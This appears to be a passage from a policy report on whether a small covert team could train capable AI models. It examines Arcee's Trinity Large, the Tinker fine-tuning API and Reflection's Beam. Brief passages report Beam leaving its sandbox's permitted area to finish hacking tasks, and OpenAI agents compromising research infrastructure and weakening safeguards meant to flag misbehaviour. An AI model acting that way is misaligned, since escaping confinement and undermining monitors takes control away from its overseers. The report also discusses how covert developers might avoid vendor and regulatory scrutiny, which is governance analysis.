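If the busiest expert gets three times the average, MaxVio is 2. In the failed runs it stayed steady for a while and then suddenly climbed. The team lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) and made two small changes to how the model rescales its intermediate results. Each change helped for a time, but the collapse came back. Since the cluster was available for only a little over 30 days, Sirovatka and colleagues then made six changes at once:

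- a new way of balancing the experts
- 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit in most of the model
- a penalty, called z-loss, that stops the scores behind the model's predictions from growing without limit
- a second penalty for uneven use of the experts within a single text
- six ordinary layers without experts at the start of the model, instead of three
- a rule that tokens can't draw on a different document that happens to sit in the same stretch of text

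The new balancing method shows how much research this took. The router gives every expert a score for each token and adds a bias, a number that makes the expert more or less likely to be chosen. In the standard method, which comes from DeepSeek, the software raises the bias by a fixed amount if an expert got too few tokens and lowers it by the same amount if it got too many. The bias can never settle, because even a tiny imbalance triggers a full-sized correction. Arcee's version makes the correction depend on the imbalance:

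correction = λ × tanh(κ × v), where v = (average − expert's tokens) ÷ average

The tanh function is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small, and it never exceeds 1. With Arcee's setting of κ = 2, an expert that receives half the average number of tokens gets 76% of the full correction λ, and one that receives 1% fewer than average gets 2%. The software also averages the corrections over successive steps to smooth out noise.

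After the six changes, the experts stayed balanced and the run finished without any sudden jumps in the loss. The team had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which was responsible. One of them, the z-loss, was inactive at first because a bug had set its weight to zero, the kind of silent error that makes large runs risky. The engineers noticed only later, when the scores kept growing. They switched it on mid-run at a hundredth of the planned strength, because larger values disrupted training.

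The team also changed the data software during the run because it had been placing pieces of a long document in consecutive batches, which skewed those batches towards a single subject. Before the last phase of training, they added a buffer that draws pieces from thousands of documents at random. Step-to-step variation in the loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, though a change in the data at the same point may explain part of the improvement.

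Fixing the collapse took people who understood the model and could invent or adapt a method within days, which a cluster vendor's normal service would not have provided. A covert developer could avoid much of this risk by copying a design that someone else has already trained successfully, and the published account of Trinity Large makes its design easier to copy.

### Being first on new chips

The developers of PyTorch, a free software library, release a test version every night. B300s were so new that early test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support them, while later ones ran more slowly on them. The engineers found a good version by binary search, repeatedly testing one from the middle of the remaining range and using the result to decide whether to look earlier or later. Later in the run, upgrading to a test version of PyTorch 2.11 made training about 5% faster.

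The GPUs also repeatedly reported errors, which became less common as new firmware arrived. Atkins recalled that the data centre had to take the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Sirovatka described being a cluster's first user as "not so nice in general", which fits Reka's finding that used clusters were more stable.

The team prepared for failures with spare servers, fast shared storage and a data loader that could restart quickly. An alarm went off if no training step finished within three minutes. Steps averaged about 22 seconds later in the run, so the alarm meant that about eight were missing. In the slides, Sirovatka calls TorchFT, which lets healthy groups of GPUs continue after a failure, "nice in theory", and lists monitoring and full restarts as the alternative. Monitoring and full restarts are good enough at 2,048 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, the run would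 have had about 33 interruptions, and the true number was probably higher because the machines were so new.

Arcee accepted these problems to save time. Atkins told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, and that by then competitors would have had newer models. A covert developer without competitors could instead rent older, well-tested GPUs that the free software fully supports.

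### A tenth of the rated speed

Trinity Large activates 13 billion parameters per token, so its training compute was:

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Arcee AI says pretraining took 33 days. Dividing the total operations by 2,048 GPUs and 33 days gives about 230 trillion operations per second per GPU. In the eight-GPU servers that Arcee used, a B300 is rated at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run averaged about 10% of the rated speed. This figure combines MFU and goodput, since the 33 days include any stops. By the same calculation, Reflection's Beam reached about 13%.

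It is unclear whether the 33 days include the failed attempts. If ten of those days went to failed attempts, the successful run took 23 days, with each GPU averaging about 330 trillion operations per second, or 14% of its rated speed.

The standard formula also omits the arithmetic attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones. Based on the model's dimensions, including it would add at most a fifth to the total, which would raise the 10% to about 12%.

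Most of the shortfall probably comes from the model's design. The GPUs have to store and exchange 400 billion parameters but calculate with only 13 billion, or one in 31, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses one in 18. A text of 8,192 tokens sends only 128 tokens to the average expert, and GPUs process such small batches inefficiently. The model's matrices are also small because its width is only 3,072, compared with 8,192 for Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. Sirovatka names the sparse experts, the narrow width and the B300s as the main problems.

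Software accounts for some of it. Trinity Large trained about as fast as DeepSeek-V3 did in PyTorch's own test of TorchTitan, but NVIDIA's Megatron benchmark on GB200s reached 857 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA reports that Arcee plans to use Megatron for future large-scale pretraining.

Arcee may still have spent its money well despite reaching a low share of the GPUs' rated speed, because sparse models learn more from each operation. A denser model would have kept the GPUs busier but might not have been better. Sirovatka and colleagues found that the pretrained Trinity Large scored about as well as the base version of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model that uses roughly 2.5 times as many parameters per token.

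### What the $20 million paid for

Reports disagree about what Arcee's $20 million paid for. VentureBeat wrote that the company committed it to "a single 33-day training run", and The Decoder also gave it as the cost of the model. Arcee's own announcement says the $20 million covered the "entire effort", including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. The four are apparently the three Trinity models and the earlier 4.5-billion-parameter model. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) likewise reports that the figure covers everything Arcee built in 2025.

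Rental prices support Arcee's account. The 33-day run used 1.62 million GPU-hours, and similar chips rented for $2.40 to $6.69 an hour in 2025 and 2026. At those rates, the run would have cost about $3.9 million to $10.8 million.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 33 days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|
| $2.40 | $3.9 million |
| $4.00 | $6.5 million |
| $6.69 | $10.9 million |
| $12.33 | $20 million |

The run alone more likely cost about $6.5 million than $20 million, which would have required Arcee to pay nearly twice the highest of these market prices. Nano and Mini used at most 920,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.2 million at $2.40 an hour. Salaries for 30 people over six months, at $200,000 a year each, would add $3 million. The remaining $8 million or so would have to cover DatologyAI's data, post-training, storage, the small model and any failed attempts outside the 33 days.

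It was still a large bet for Arcee. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that, according to chief executive Mark McQuade, the company had $30 million in the bank and decided to spend 65–70% of it. Arcee also turned away most of its paying customers so that its researchers could work on the models. A wealthy covert developer could afford several attempts at this price, but would probably find it harder to recruit 13 capable people who would keep the secret for six months than to find the money.

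### How far behind the frontier

Trinity Large is big for a small company's model, but it was trained with far less compute than frontier models. Meta used 29 times as much for Llama 3 405B in 2024. The leading companies no longer publish their figures, so their current runs have to be estimated. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs running for 100 days at Beam's steady speed would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times as much as Trinity Large's training. Some companies have clusters that large, so the biggest current runs probably use hundreds of times as much compute as Trinity Large did.

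The gap in test scores looks much smaller. Arcee's first release, in January 2026, had little post-training and was roughly level with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was nine months old. In April Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a version trained to reason before answering. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 24% to 96% without any new pretraining of comparable size. VentureBeat compares this version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time:

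| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (tasks for AI agents) | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.2 | 75.6 |

The models scored nearly the same on the first two tests, but Opus was 12 points ahead on the software test, which is harder to do well on with narrow training. The Decoder also found Trinity well behind on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test scientific and general knowledge. Anthropic and its competitors have released several much stronger models since April, while Arcee has not announced a larger one, so by December 2026 Trinity Large was well short of the frontier on any demanding test.

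Arcee's success shows that 13 people with good vendors can train a model that would have been among the best in the world about two years earlier. Whether a team of this size could break a limit on AI training depends on where the limit is set. It could break a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would cover Trinity Large. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and Trinity Large would have needed 7.5 times as much training compute to reach that.

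The same team could not reach frontier scale just by training for longer on the same cluster. At the same speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about eight months and cost $49 million at $4 per GPU-hour. A run using as much compute as Llama 3 would take more than two and a half years, and 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take 27 years. A covert developer trying to match the current frontier would need tens of thousands of GPUs. At that scale, failures happen many times a day and full restarts waste much more time than on Arcee's cluster.

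Better infrastructure engineers would help considerably in between. A team that matched the 857 trillion operations per second of NVIDIA's benchmark would cut the eight months to about 66 days on the same 2,048 GPUs. Few teams would reach that speed with a real model, but even half of it would save almost four months and more than $20 million. The savings would easily cover the cost of hiring such a team at ten times Trinity's size, but for a run of Trinity's size they would be only a few million dollars, and a rich developer might not bother.

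In September 2026 Arcee raised at least $150 million, according to a source who spoke to Garfinkle, at a valuation of $1 billion before the new investment. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, lists Arcee as a partner for open models. Arcee also plans what NVIDIA calls an "AI factory", a standard system for training and running the Trinity models. McQuade wants to keep up with GLM Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and leave competition over closed models to companies with far more money. Atkins wants to keep the research and engineering teams small.

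## Tinker: training through a programming interface

Arcee rented engineers along with its GPUs, but its researchers still had to run a training program on 2,048 chips. Customers of a training API don't manage GPUs at all. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched its training API, Tinker, in October 2025. It ended the waiting list that December, so anyone can now sign up. Tinker takes over more infrastructure work than a managed cluster does, but only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

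### One round of training

Suppose a customer wants to improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning. Its program, a short loop written in Python, runs on a laptop and sends requests to the company's servers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes four main calls:

1. **sample:** The customer sends a batch of problems. One group of GPUs, the samplers, writes answers and returns them, and the customer's program marks them.
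2. **forward_backward:** The customer sends the answers back with their marks. A second group of GPUs runs them through the model and computes the gradients. The GPUs add these to any gradients from earlier requests but leave the model unchanged, so the customer can build up a large batch in pieces.
3. **optim_step:** The optimizer uses the accumulated gradients to correct the model.
4. **save_state:** The company stores the trained weights and the optimizer's running averages, so that training can resume from the same point.

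The samplers keep using an old snapshot of the model until the customer's program makes them load the new one, and then the loop starts again. A customer who already has good example answers can skip the sampling and train on those directly.

Tinker handles everything else out of the customer's sight. If a GPU fails during a request, Tinker restores the training state on healthy GPUs and repeats the work while the customer's program waits. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company has twice moved the whole service to newer GPUs without downtime. A Tinker customer might not notice such a change, whereas Arcee's engineers had to search for a software version that ran well on their new chips.

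### LoRA: small matrices on shared machines

Tinker leaves the original model as it is and trains small additions to it, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Part of a layer normally multiplies its input X by a matrix of parameters W. With LoRA, it computes:

Y = XW + s × XAB

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. The number s scales the addition. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The customer chooses the rank r, which is a small number. B usually starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original.

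Full fine-tuning changes d × k parameters per matrix, while LoRA trains r × (d + k). For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 32, that is:

- full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 parameters
- LoRA: 32 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 524,288 parameters, or 0.8% as many

LoRA's lower memory use lets customers share machines. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes per customer. With LoRA, the fixed weights take only 2 bytes per parameter, and all customers can share the same 140 gigabytes. If the additions come to 0.8% of the model, each customer adds about 9 gigabytes. Ten customers then need about 230 gigabytes instead of 11,200, or three H100s instead of 140, not counting activations. LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic, because the GPUs don't compute corrections for W.

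Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* compares a pool of machines to one large training run that several customers share. The pool runs in regular "clock cycles", and in each cycle it can compute gradients and update weights for several LoRA models, often from different customers. A customer with a small job therefore doesn't pay for a cluster that sits idle while the customer's program scores answers.

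According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small datasets, but learns less efficiently once a dataset exceeds what the small matrices can hold. It is no use for pretraining because a new model's W starts as random numbers, which LoRA doesn't change.

### Models, prices and limits

By November 2026, Tinker offered more than 20 models with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Customers pay for each token they process. The table shows a selection from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, with prices per million tokens at each model's shortest text limit.

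| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $25.00 | $32.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $12.15 | $14.58 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $4.68 | $5.61 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.45 | $0.40 |

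The two Inkling models are the company's own. The others come from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI, which have published the weights.

A serious project costs thousands of dollars. For example, in 60 steps of reinforcement learning, each with a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens, the customer samples 600 million tokens and then trains on them. This costs about $34,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1,500 with Inkling 2 Small, plus a little for reading the problems. With the Kimi model, the work takes roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Trinity Large. A limit that counted only the customer's own compute would not cover this project.

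These prices would be too high for pretraining even if Tinker allowed it. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens at Inkling 2 Small's price would cost $25.5 million, about four times the likely rent for Arcee's run, though Inkling 2 Small uses somewhat more parameters per token than Trinity Large.

Tinker's maximum text length ranges from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the model. Saved checkpoints are free up to 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints and then cost $0.10 per gigabyte a month, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new*. The company also drops older models, and has removed all the Llama models it offered at launch. A LoRA addition works only with the model it was trained with, so a customer whose model is dropped has to start again with another one or continue elsewhere. Only two raw pretrained models remain, with 9 and 35 billion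 parameters, so customers can no longer use Tinker to control all of a large model's training after pretraining.

### What customers have made

Thinking Machines Lab presents about 15 customer projects on its website. The table gives five examples that compare the same model before and after training:

| Customer | Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | Qwen3-4B | Answering factual questions by searching the web | 50.0% | 83.9% |
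| AfterQuery | GPT-OSS-20B | Working at a computer's command line | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| Trajectory | GPT-OSS-120B | Professional office tasks | 5% | 25% |
| Mercor | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Professional office tasks | 11.5% | 22.9% |
| Architect Labs | Kimi K2.5 | Writing code for chip designs | 48.4% | 54.5% |

Exa's small model beat an untrained model almost 60 times its size, which scored 77.4% with the same search tools. The investment company Bridgewater trained a model to pick out relevant financial information. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost a fourteenth as much to run. Axiom Math used Tinker for a system that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students, although it solved four of them after the time limit.

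The company chose these examples, and failed projects don't appear on its website. Most of the gains are also on one narrow kind of task. Mercor trained its model on 1,240 tasks from banking, law and consulting, and the model still failed more than three-quarters of the test tasks. Fine-tuning can make an open model very good at a particular job, but these examples give little evidence that it would turn one into a frontier model.

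Customers credit Tinker with saving them infrastructure work. Hammad Bashir, chief technology officer of the database company Chroma, called it "the only way our small team could have pulled this off". Eddie Zhou of Glean, which makes search software for companies, said his team could concentrate on data and designing the rewards. Neither said how many engineers their company saved by using Tinker.

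An AI model can do part of the remaining work. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model on its own. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and it reduced the error on new data by about 15%. This was an easy case because the trained model had only 4 billion parameters, but it suggests that simple projects may soon need hardly any specialists.

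### What the company holds and may inspect

The operator of a managed cluster can recognise a training run from GPU activity and storage traffic, but Thinking Machines Lab receives the training text, the prompts and the model's answers. It encrypts this data in storage and in transit, but its GPUs have to process the tokens unencrypted. It also holds the trained weights and every saved checkpoint, and it knows how much each account uses. Since it has the original model too, it could run the customer's finished model and test its capabilities. The customer's grading program stays on the customer's computer, so the company sees the scores but not how they were calculated.

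How much the company looks at is less clear. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to review customers' activity and content, automatically or by hand, but do not require it to. The company promises not to train its own models on customer content. Its list of subcontractors includes OpenAI's moderation service, which suggests that software screens at least some text. That service checks for material such as threats and sexual content, so it would be unlikely to flag a covert project that trains on mathematics or ordinary program code.

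The rules for customers include several that a covert developer would probably break. They may not:

- hide their identity or misrepresent whom they work for
- buy, sell or pass on access keys without permission
- use Tinker for anything illegal
- use it to develop products that compete with the company's own
- use it if they are on a US sanctions list, or if someone on such a list owns half of them or more

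Thinking Machines Lab can suspend an account immediately if it suspects fraud or a breach of these rules. The separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) covers the Inkling weights and modified versions of them, including copies that customers download.

Tinker's terms require customers to give accurate account details and confirm that they are not under sanctions, but the terms describe no check of documents or company ownership. A customer can start with an account and a credit card, whereas a buyer of 2,048 GPUs has to negotiate with the vendor's staff and show that it can pay $72 million a year. The company behind Tinker may therefore know exactly what a model is being trained to do without knowing who is training it, unless a law requires it to find out.

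If a court or regulator demands the customer's data, the company must warn the customer first wherever the law allows. An investigator can therefore keep an inquiry secret only if the law prohibits the warning.

### What a covert developer could do with it

A covert developer would need almost no infrastructure staff to use Tinker. One or two researchers could write the training loop, prepare the data and design the rewards, and the company publishes recipes for common methods. But they could not use Tinker to pretrain a frontier model, which is what a ban would most likely cover.

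However, they would start from a strong model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens (*Inkling*, 2026). By the usual formula, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times as much as Trinity Large and slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A customer gets the benefit of that compute for a few dollars per million tokens. So Tinker matters more for rules about what a model can do, or about modifying existing models, than for a limit on training compute.

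A developer that had pretrained its own model in secret might also want Tinker for the later stages of training. The terms mention customers' own models, but the public list of models for training doesn't include an option to upload one. If the company agreed to host the secret model, the developer would have to hand over its complete weights.

Such a developer could also use Loops, a training service from Baseten, which mainly runs finished models for other companies. Its calls are nearly the same as Tinker's, and some have the same names. Loops also lets customers download their checkpoints. They can pay by the token, as with Tinker, or rent dedicated GPUs, which keep costing money until the customer ends the run. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that has similar calls and supports both LoRA and training all of a model's weights.

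Similar API calls make it easier to move between services or leave them. In *Tinker* (2025), a request for community projects, Thinking Machines Lab invited programmers to write a version of Tinker that people could run on their own machines. A covert developer could test its methods on Tinker with harmless data, then privately run much the same training loop with the data that matters. At two bytes per parameter, even Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on three servers with eight B300s each. Training needs some more memory, but a cluster of that size is still small enough to rent without attracting much attention. The developer would then again need at least one engineer to keep the cluster running.

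## Reflection's Beam: what a developer still builds itself at 10,000 GPUs

Tinker's customers can run reinforcement learning without managing a GPU, but only on the models that Thinking Machines Lab offers. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on its own model, Beam, for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs. The run used about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used to pretrain Beam. Reflection apparently rented all of these machines, but it wrote much of the software that kept them working.

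### Whose GPUs they were

The infrastructure chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* does not name the owner of the GPUs, mentioning only "the provider" and "our partners". Press reports narrow the possibilities. Beam trained on GB300s, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed in June to rent such chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) describes a second contract for GB300s, also through 2029. An earlier supplier, GMI Cloud (2025), announced in November 2025 that it would provide GPUs for training Reflection's models.

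The reinforcement learning most likely ran on Colossus 2. At $4 per GPU-hour, a contract worth $150 million a month pays for about 51,000 GPUs, while one worth $1 billion over three and a half years pays for only about 8,000. It is less clear where the pretraining ran, because it may have started before either contract.

Reflection had no need to hide from these vendors. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, describes it as a New York company that already has deals with several US government agencies. A covert developer would lack that reputation, and SpaceX's AI business trains large models itself.

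### Placing jobs and replacing machines

CoreWeave and other managed-cluster vendors include scheduling and repairs in their service. Reflection wrote its own software for both, probably in part because it used several clusters from different providers and wanted them all to work the same way.

Beam's scheduler ranks all jobs in one strict priority order. Each job has a required number of server groups, a required group size, and a minimum health grade. Reflection kept two spare servers per rack, or 11% of its machines. Experienced vendors keep 2–6%, but Reflection's spares ran less important jobs until the main run needed them.

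A second program looks for faulty servers and takes them out of use. It reboots or power-cycles each one, and hands it to the vendor if that fails. It also tracks servers that fail the same check twice. Meta and NVIDIA publish free tools for parts of this job, so a covert developer would not have to write all of it itself.

### What the failures cost

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Reflection gave Beam a shorter phase called midtraining, which taught it to handle long texts. The report gives these figures for the two phases:

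| Phase | Duration | MFU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, whole run | 21.9 days | 18% (21% in steady running) | 77.0% |
| Pretraining, final part | 3.4 days | not given | 92.3% |
| Midtraining, texts up to 32,000 tokens | 69 hours | 13.7% | 81.3% |
| Midtraining, texts up to 512,000 tokens | 24.8 hours | 7.7% | 86.1% |

The MFU on long texts is low partly because Reflection doesn't count the arithmetic for attention, which is about 2% of the total in pretraining but grows quickly with text length.

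Pretraining lost about 3.3 days, not counting the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other things. That averages 47 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries, but the median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step. Most of the loss must therefore have come from repeating work since the last checkpoint and from a few long outages. Several power failures, for instance, stopped the entire fleet.

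After a restart, even a quick one, the GPUs took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. Nineteen times, the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. This slow period lowers average MFU but not goodput, so a developer that watched only goodput would miss it.

A batch of fixes, including better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint interval and stronger hardware checks, raised goodput to 92.3%. With that goodput from the beginning, pretraining would have taken about 18.3 days instead of 20.2. The difference is 285,000 GPU-hours, or $1.1 million at $4 per GPU-hour. A wealthy covert developer could pay that instead of making the fixes. Reflection is already training a larger model, so the fixes will keep saving it GPU time.

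Like Reka, Reflection also found that the number of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own software. Its engineers could shorten each interruption, but only a better cluster would have greatly reduced the number.

### Launch checks and tracing

Reflection treats the start of a training run like a commercial product release. One person is responsible for preparing each launch. The engineers freeze the code, run the final version on a small part of the cluster, and compare the loss, speed and memory use with what they expected. When they move to new chips, they also test each important routine against a simple reference version and check that the loss does not drift.

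Freezing the code can keep out fixes that the run turns out to need. During pretraining, the job crashed when its credentials for other services expired. A fix existed but had missed the deadline for the frozen version, so the engineers had to add it mid-run.

On about 6,000 GPUs, Reflection needed 15 seconds per step just to collect measurements of the model's health, because the GPUs had to combine each measurement separately. Reflection wrote its own system, which combines many at once and takes about one second. A team with a few hundred GPUs might never notice the problem.

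The training program also records when each phase of a step starts and ends on every machine, along with the step number. The engineers used these timelines to find delays and calculate goodput automatically. The records go to Datadog, a commercial monitoring service. Another company, incident.io, sends the alerts, an outside service receives the loss, and Google's cloud stores the training data. So although Reflection built its own infrastructure, it still depended on outsiders who could see a large training run. A covert developer could run free substitutes for these services on its own machines, but this would mean more work for a small team.

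### Reinforcement learning runs several systems at once

In pretraining, nearly all the GPUs do the same job. Beam's reinforcement learning instead needed several different systems to work together:

1. Serving GPUs run the current model, which reads a task and chooses an action, such as a command to type.
2. A sandbox, a closed-off computer environment made for one attempt, carries out the command and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action.
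3. Automatic tests mark the finished attempt. For some tasks, a separate AI model, the judge, reviews attempts that passed and can overrule the tests.
4. The training GPUs collect marked attempts into a batch and correct the model.
5. The serving GPUs load the new weights, check that they arrived intact, and continue.

All five steps run at the same time for different attempts. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 serving GPUs for every training GPU, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 of the 10,500 were training at any moment. The engineers changed the number of training GPUs several times without starting over.

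The campaign produced more than 100 million attempts, or over 40 a second. A single Kubernetes cluster could not create sandboxes fast enough, so Reflection spread them over more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. A gateway sends repeated attempts at the same task to the same cluster where possible, because that cluster may already have the files they need. The sandboxes fetch most other files only when a program opens them.

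The sandboxes also have to keep the model confined. Reflection began with gVisor, free software that isolates programs from the machine underneath, but some tasks did not run properly on it, so Reflection moved them to small virtual machines. Separate software controls which internet addresses each sandbox can reach, because the model could otherwise damage outside systems or look for ways to cheat. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, Beam usually stayed within the rules, but when it could finish a hacking exercise only by leaving the permitted area, it left in four of five attempts.

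The extra systems also fail, but most of their failures are easier to contain. Reflection recorded 99 failures in the main reinforcement-learning run, and its software resolved 89 automatically. Only about 16% of the 99 hit the training GPUs and forced a restart of the whole job. When a serving GPU failed, the rest kept working and another machine repeated the lost attempts from the beginning. One fault took down several racks, but the run lost only about 7% of a batch.

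### How much of this a covert developer could avoid

Rented services cover some of these systems. Managed clusters provide working machines but don't connect the trainer, the serving GPUs and the sandboxes. Tinker connects the trainer to the serving GPUs, but the customer would have to supply the tasks, the grading and the sandboxes. Other developers face this difficulty too. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), a paper presenting a training library, explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback strains the training system because it has to coordinate several models in one pipeline.

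Free software is catching up here as well. Beam's serving GPUs ran SGLang, a free package, and Prime Intellect released the full infrastructure behind *INTELLECT-3*, whose report has only 22 authors. A covert developer could start from that code, although Beam has almost five times as many parameters as *INTELLECT-3*, and other parts of the code may break at that scale.

It could also do less reinforcement learning, or do it more slowly. Beam's reinforcement learning would take almost five months on 2,048 GPUs. Stopping early would produce a weaker model, since Reflection saw Beam's abilities keep improving with more compute.

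Spreading the work over several vendors is easier than in pretraining because a group of serving GPUs can work largely on its own and mainly needs the latest weights. For a model of Beam's size, the weights are about a terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. In principle, a covert developer could put the training GPUs with one vendor and rent the other four-fifths of the GPUs in smaller lots elsewhere. No single vendor would then see the full size of the run, but the developer would have to manage even more clusters than Reflection did.

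### Counting Reflection's people

The report lists about 229 contributors alphabetically, without giving their roles. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about Reflection, puts the company's headcount at about 230 in July 2026. The list has roughly as many names as the company had employees, so it can't show how large the infrastructure team was.

The on-call rota gives a rough lower bound on headcount. With two people on duty in 24-hour shifts, a week has 14 shifts to fill. If nobody took more than one a week, Reflection needed 14 people who could deal with a failed run, though some of them may have been researchers. The chapter also describes about ten substantial systems, from the scheduler to the sandboxes, which suggests a larger number. At a guess of two to four engineers per system, infrastructure alone would have taken 20 to 40 people, at least as many as probably worked on Trinity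 Large's model and infrastructure together.

A covert developer would not need all of them. Reflection was building a platform for a series of models on several generations of chips. A team that wanted one model from one well-run cluster could leave out the custom scheduler and accept lower goodput. It would still need people for the sandboxes and for the connection between serving and training, so ten infrastructure engineers seems more realistic than two or three.

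### Whether AI agents can do the rest

AI agents now do some of this work at the leading AI companies. OpenAI published the most detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from those figures that, between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

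Failure recovery and model serving were both central to Beam. Pretraining needed about five recoveries a day, mostly automatic. If agents could handle 79% of the cases that the automation missed, the people on call would be interrupted less often, but someone would still have to be available for the rest. Serving used about 80% of the GPUs in reinforcement learning, and it was the job OpenAI's agents did worst. SGLang reduces how much new serving code a developer has to write, but adapting it to a new model and trainer is probably the kind of task the agents often fail.

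*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's September report, bases its success rates on an AI classifier's judgments and leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This could make the agents look better or worse than they are. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warns that its staff, who choose what to delegate, may have started handing over different tasks. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%.

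Agents may be more useful for finding faults than for building new systems. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic, whose model Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. An engineer who approves such repairs could look after much more infrastructure than one who makes them.

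The closest thing to a measure of how many people agents replace is a hypothetical question OpenAI asked 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best coding agents for three months. That would cut a team of ten infrastructure engineers to six. But the answers only show what people say they would accept, at a company where they could still ask plenty of other experts.

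A covert developer would not have quite the same agents. The Rundown AI points out that frontier companies get early access to powerful models and have large budgets for running them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest users nearly ten times as much. Over 250 working days, the median use comes to $600,000, three times the salary SemiAnalysis assumes for an engineer. The developer might pay that willingly, since employing fewer engineers would leave fewer people who could reveal the project.

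Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are also getting better quickly at work that matters for AI research, though their abilities are becoming harder to measure. A covert developer would probably prefer a model it can download, such as Beam, to keep its logs private. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the best Chinese open models score higher than Beam on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at a computer's command line, where much infrastructure work is done. OpenAI's success rates are weak evidence of how well any of these models would run an unfamiliar cluster.

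Giving agents control of the infrastructure also creates a risk that a small team would struggle to manage. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service that runs its training sandboxes. In October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag AI misbehaviour. OpenAI had security staff to investigate and other work for its GPUs in the meantime. A covert developer with six engineers might not notice such a change, and couldn't ask its vendor for help without explaining what the agents were doing.

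## The proposal that cloud providers identify and report large training customers

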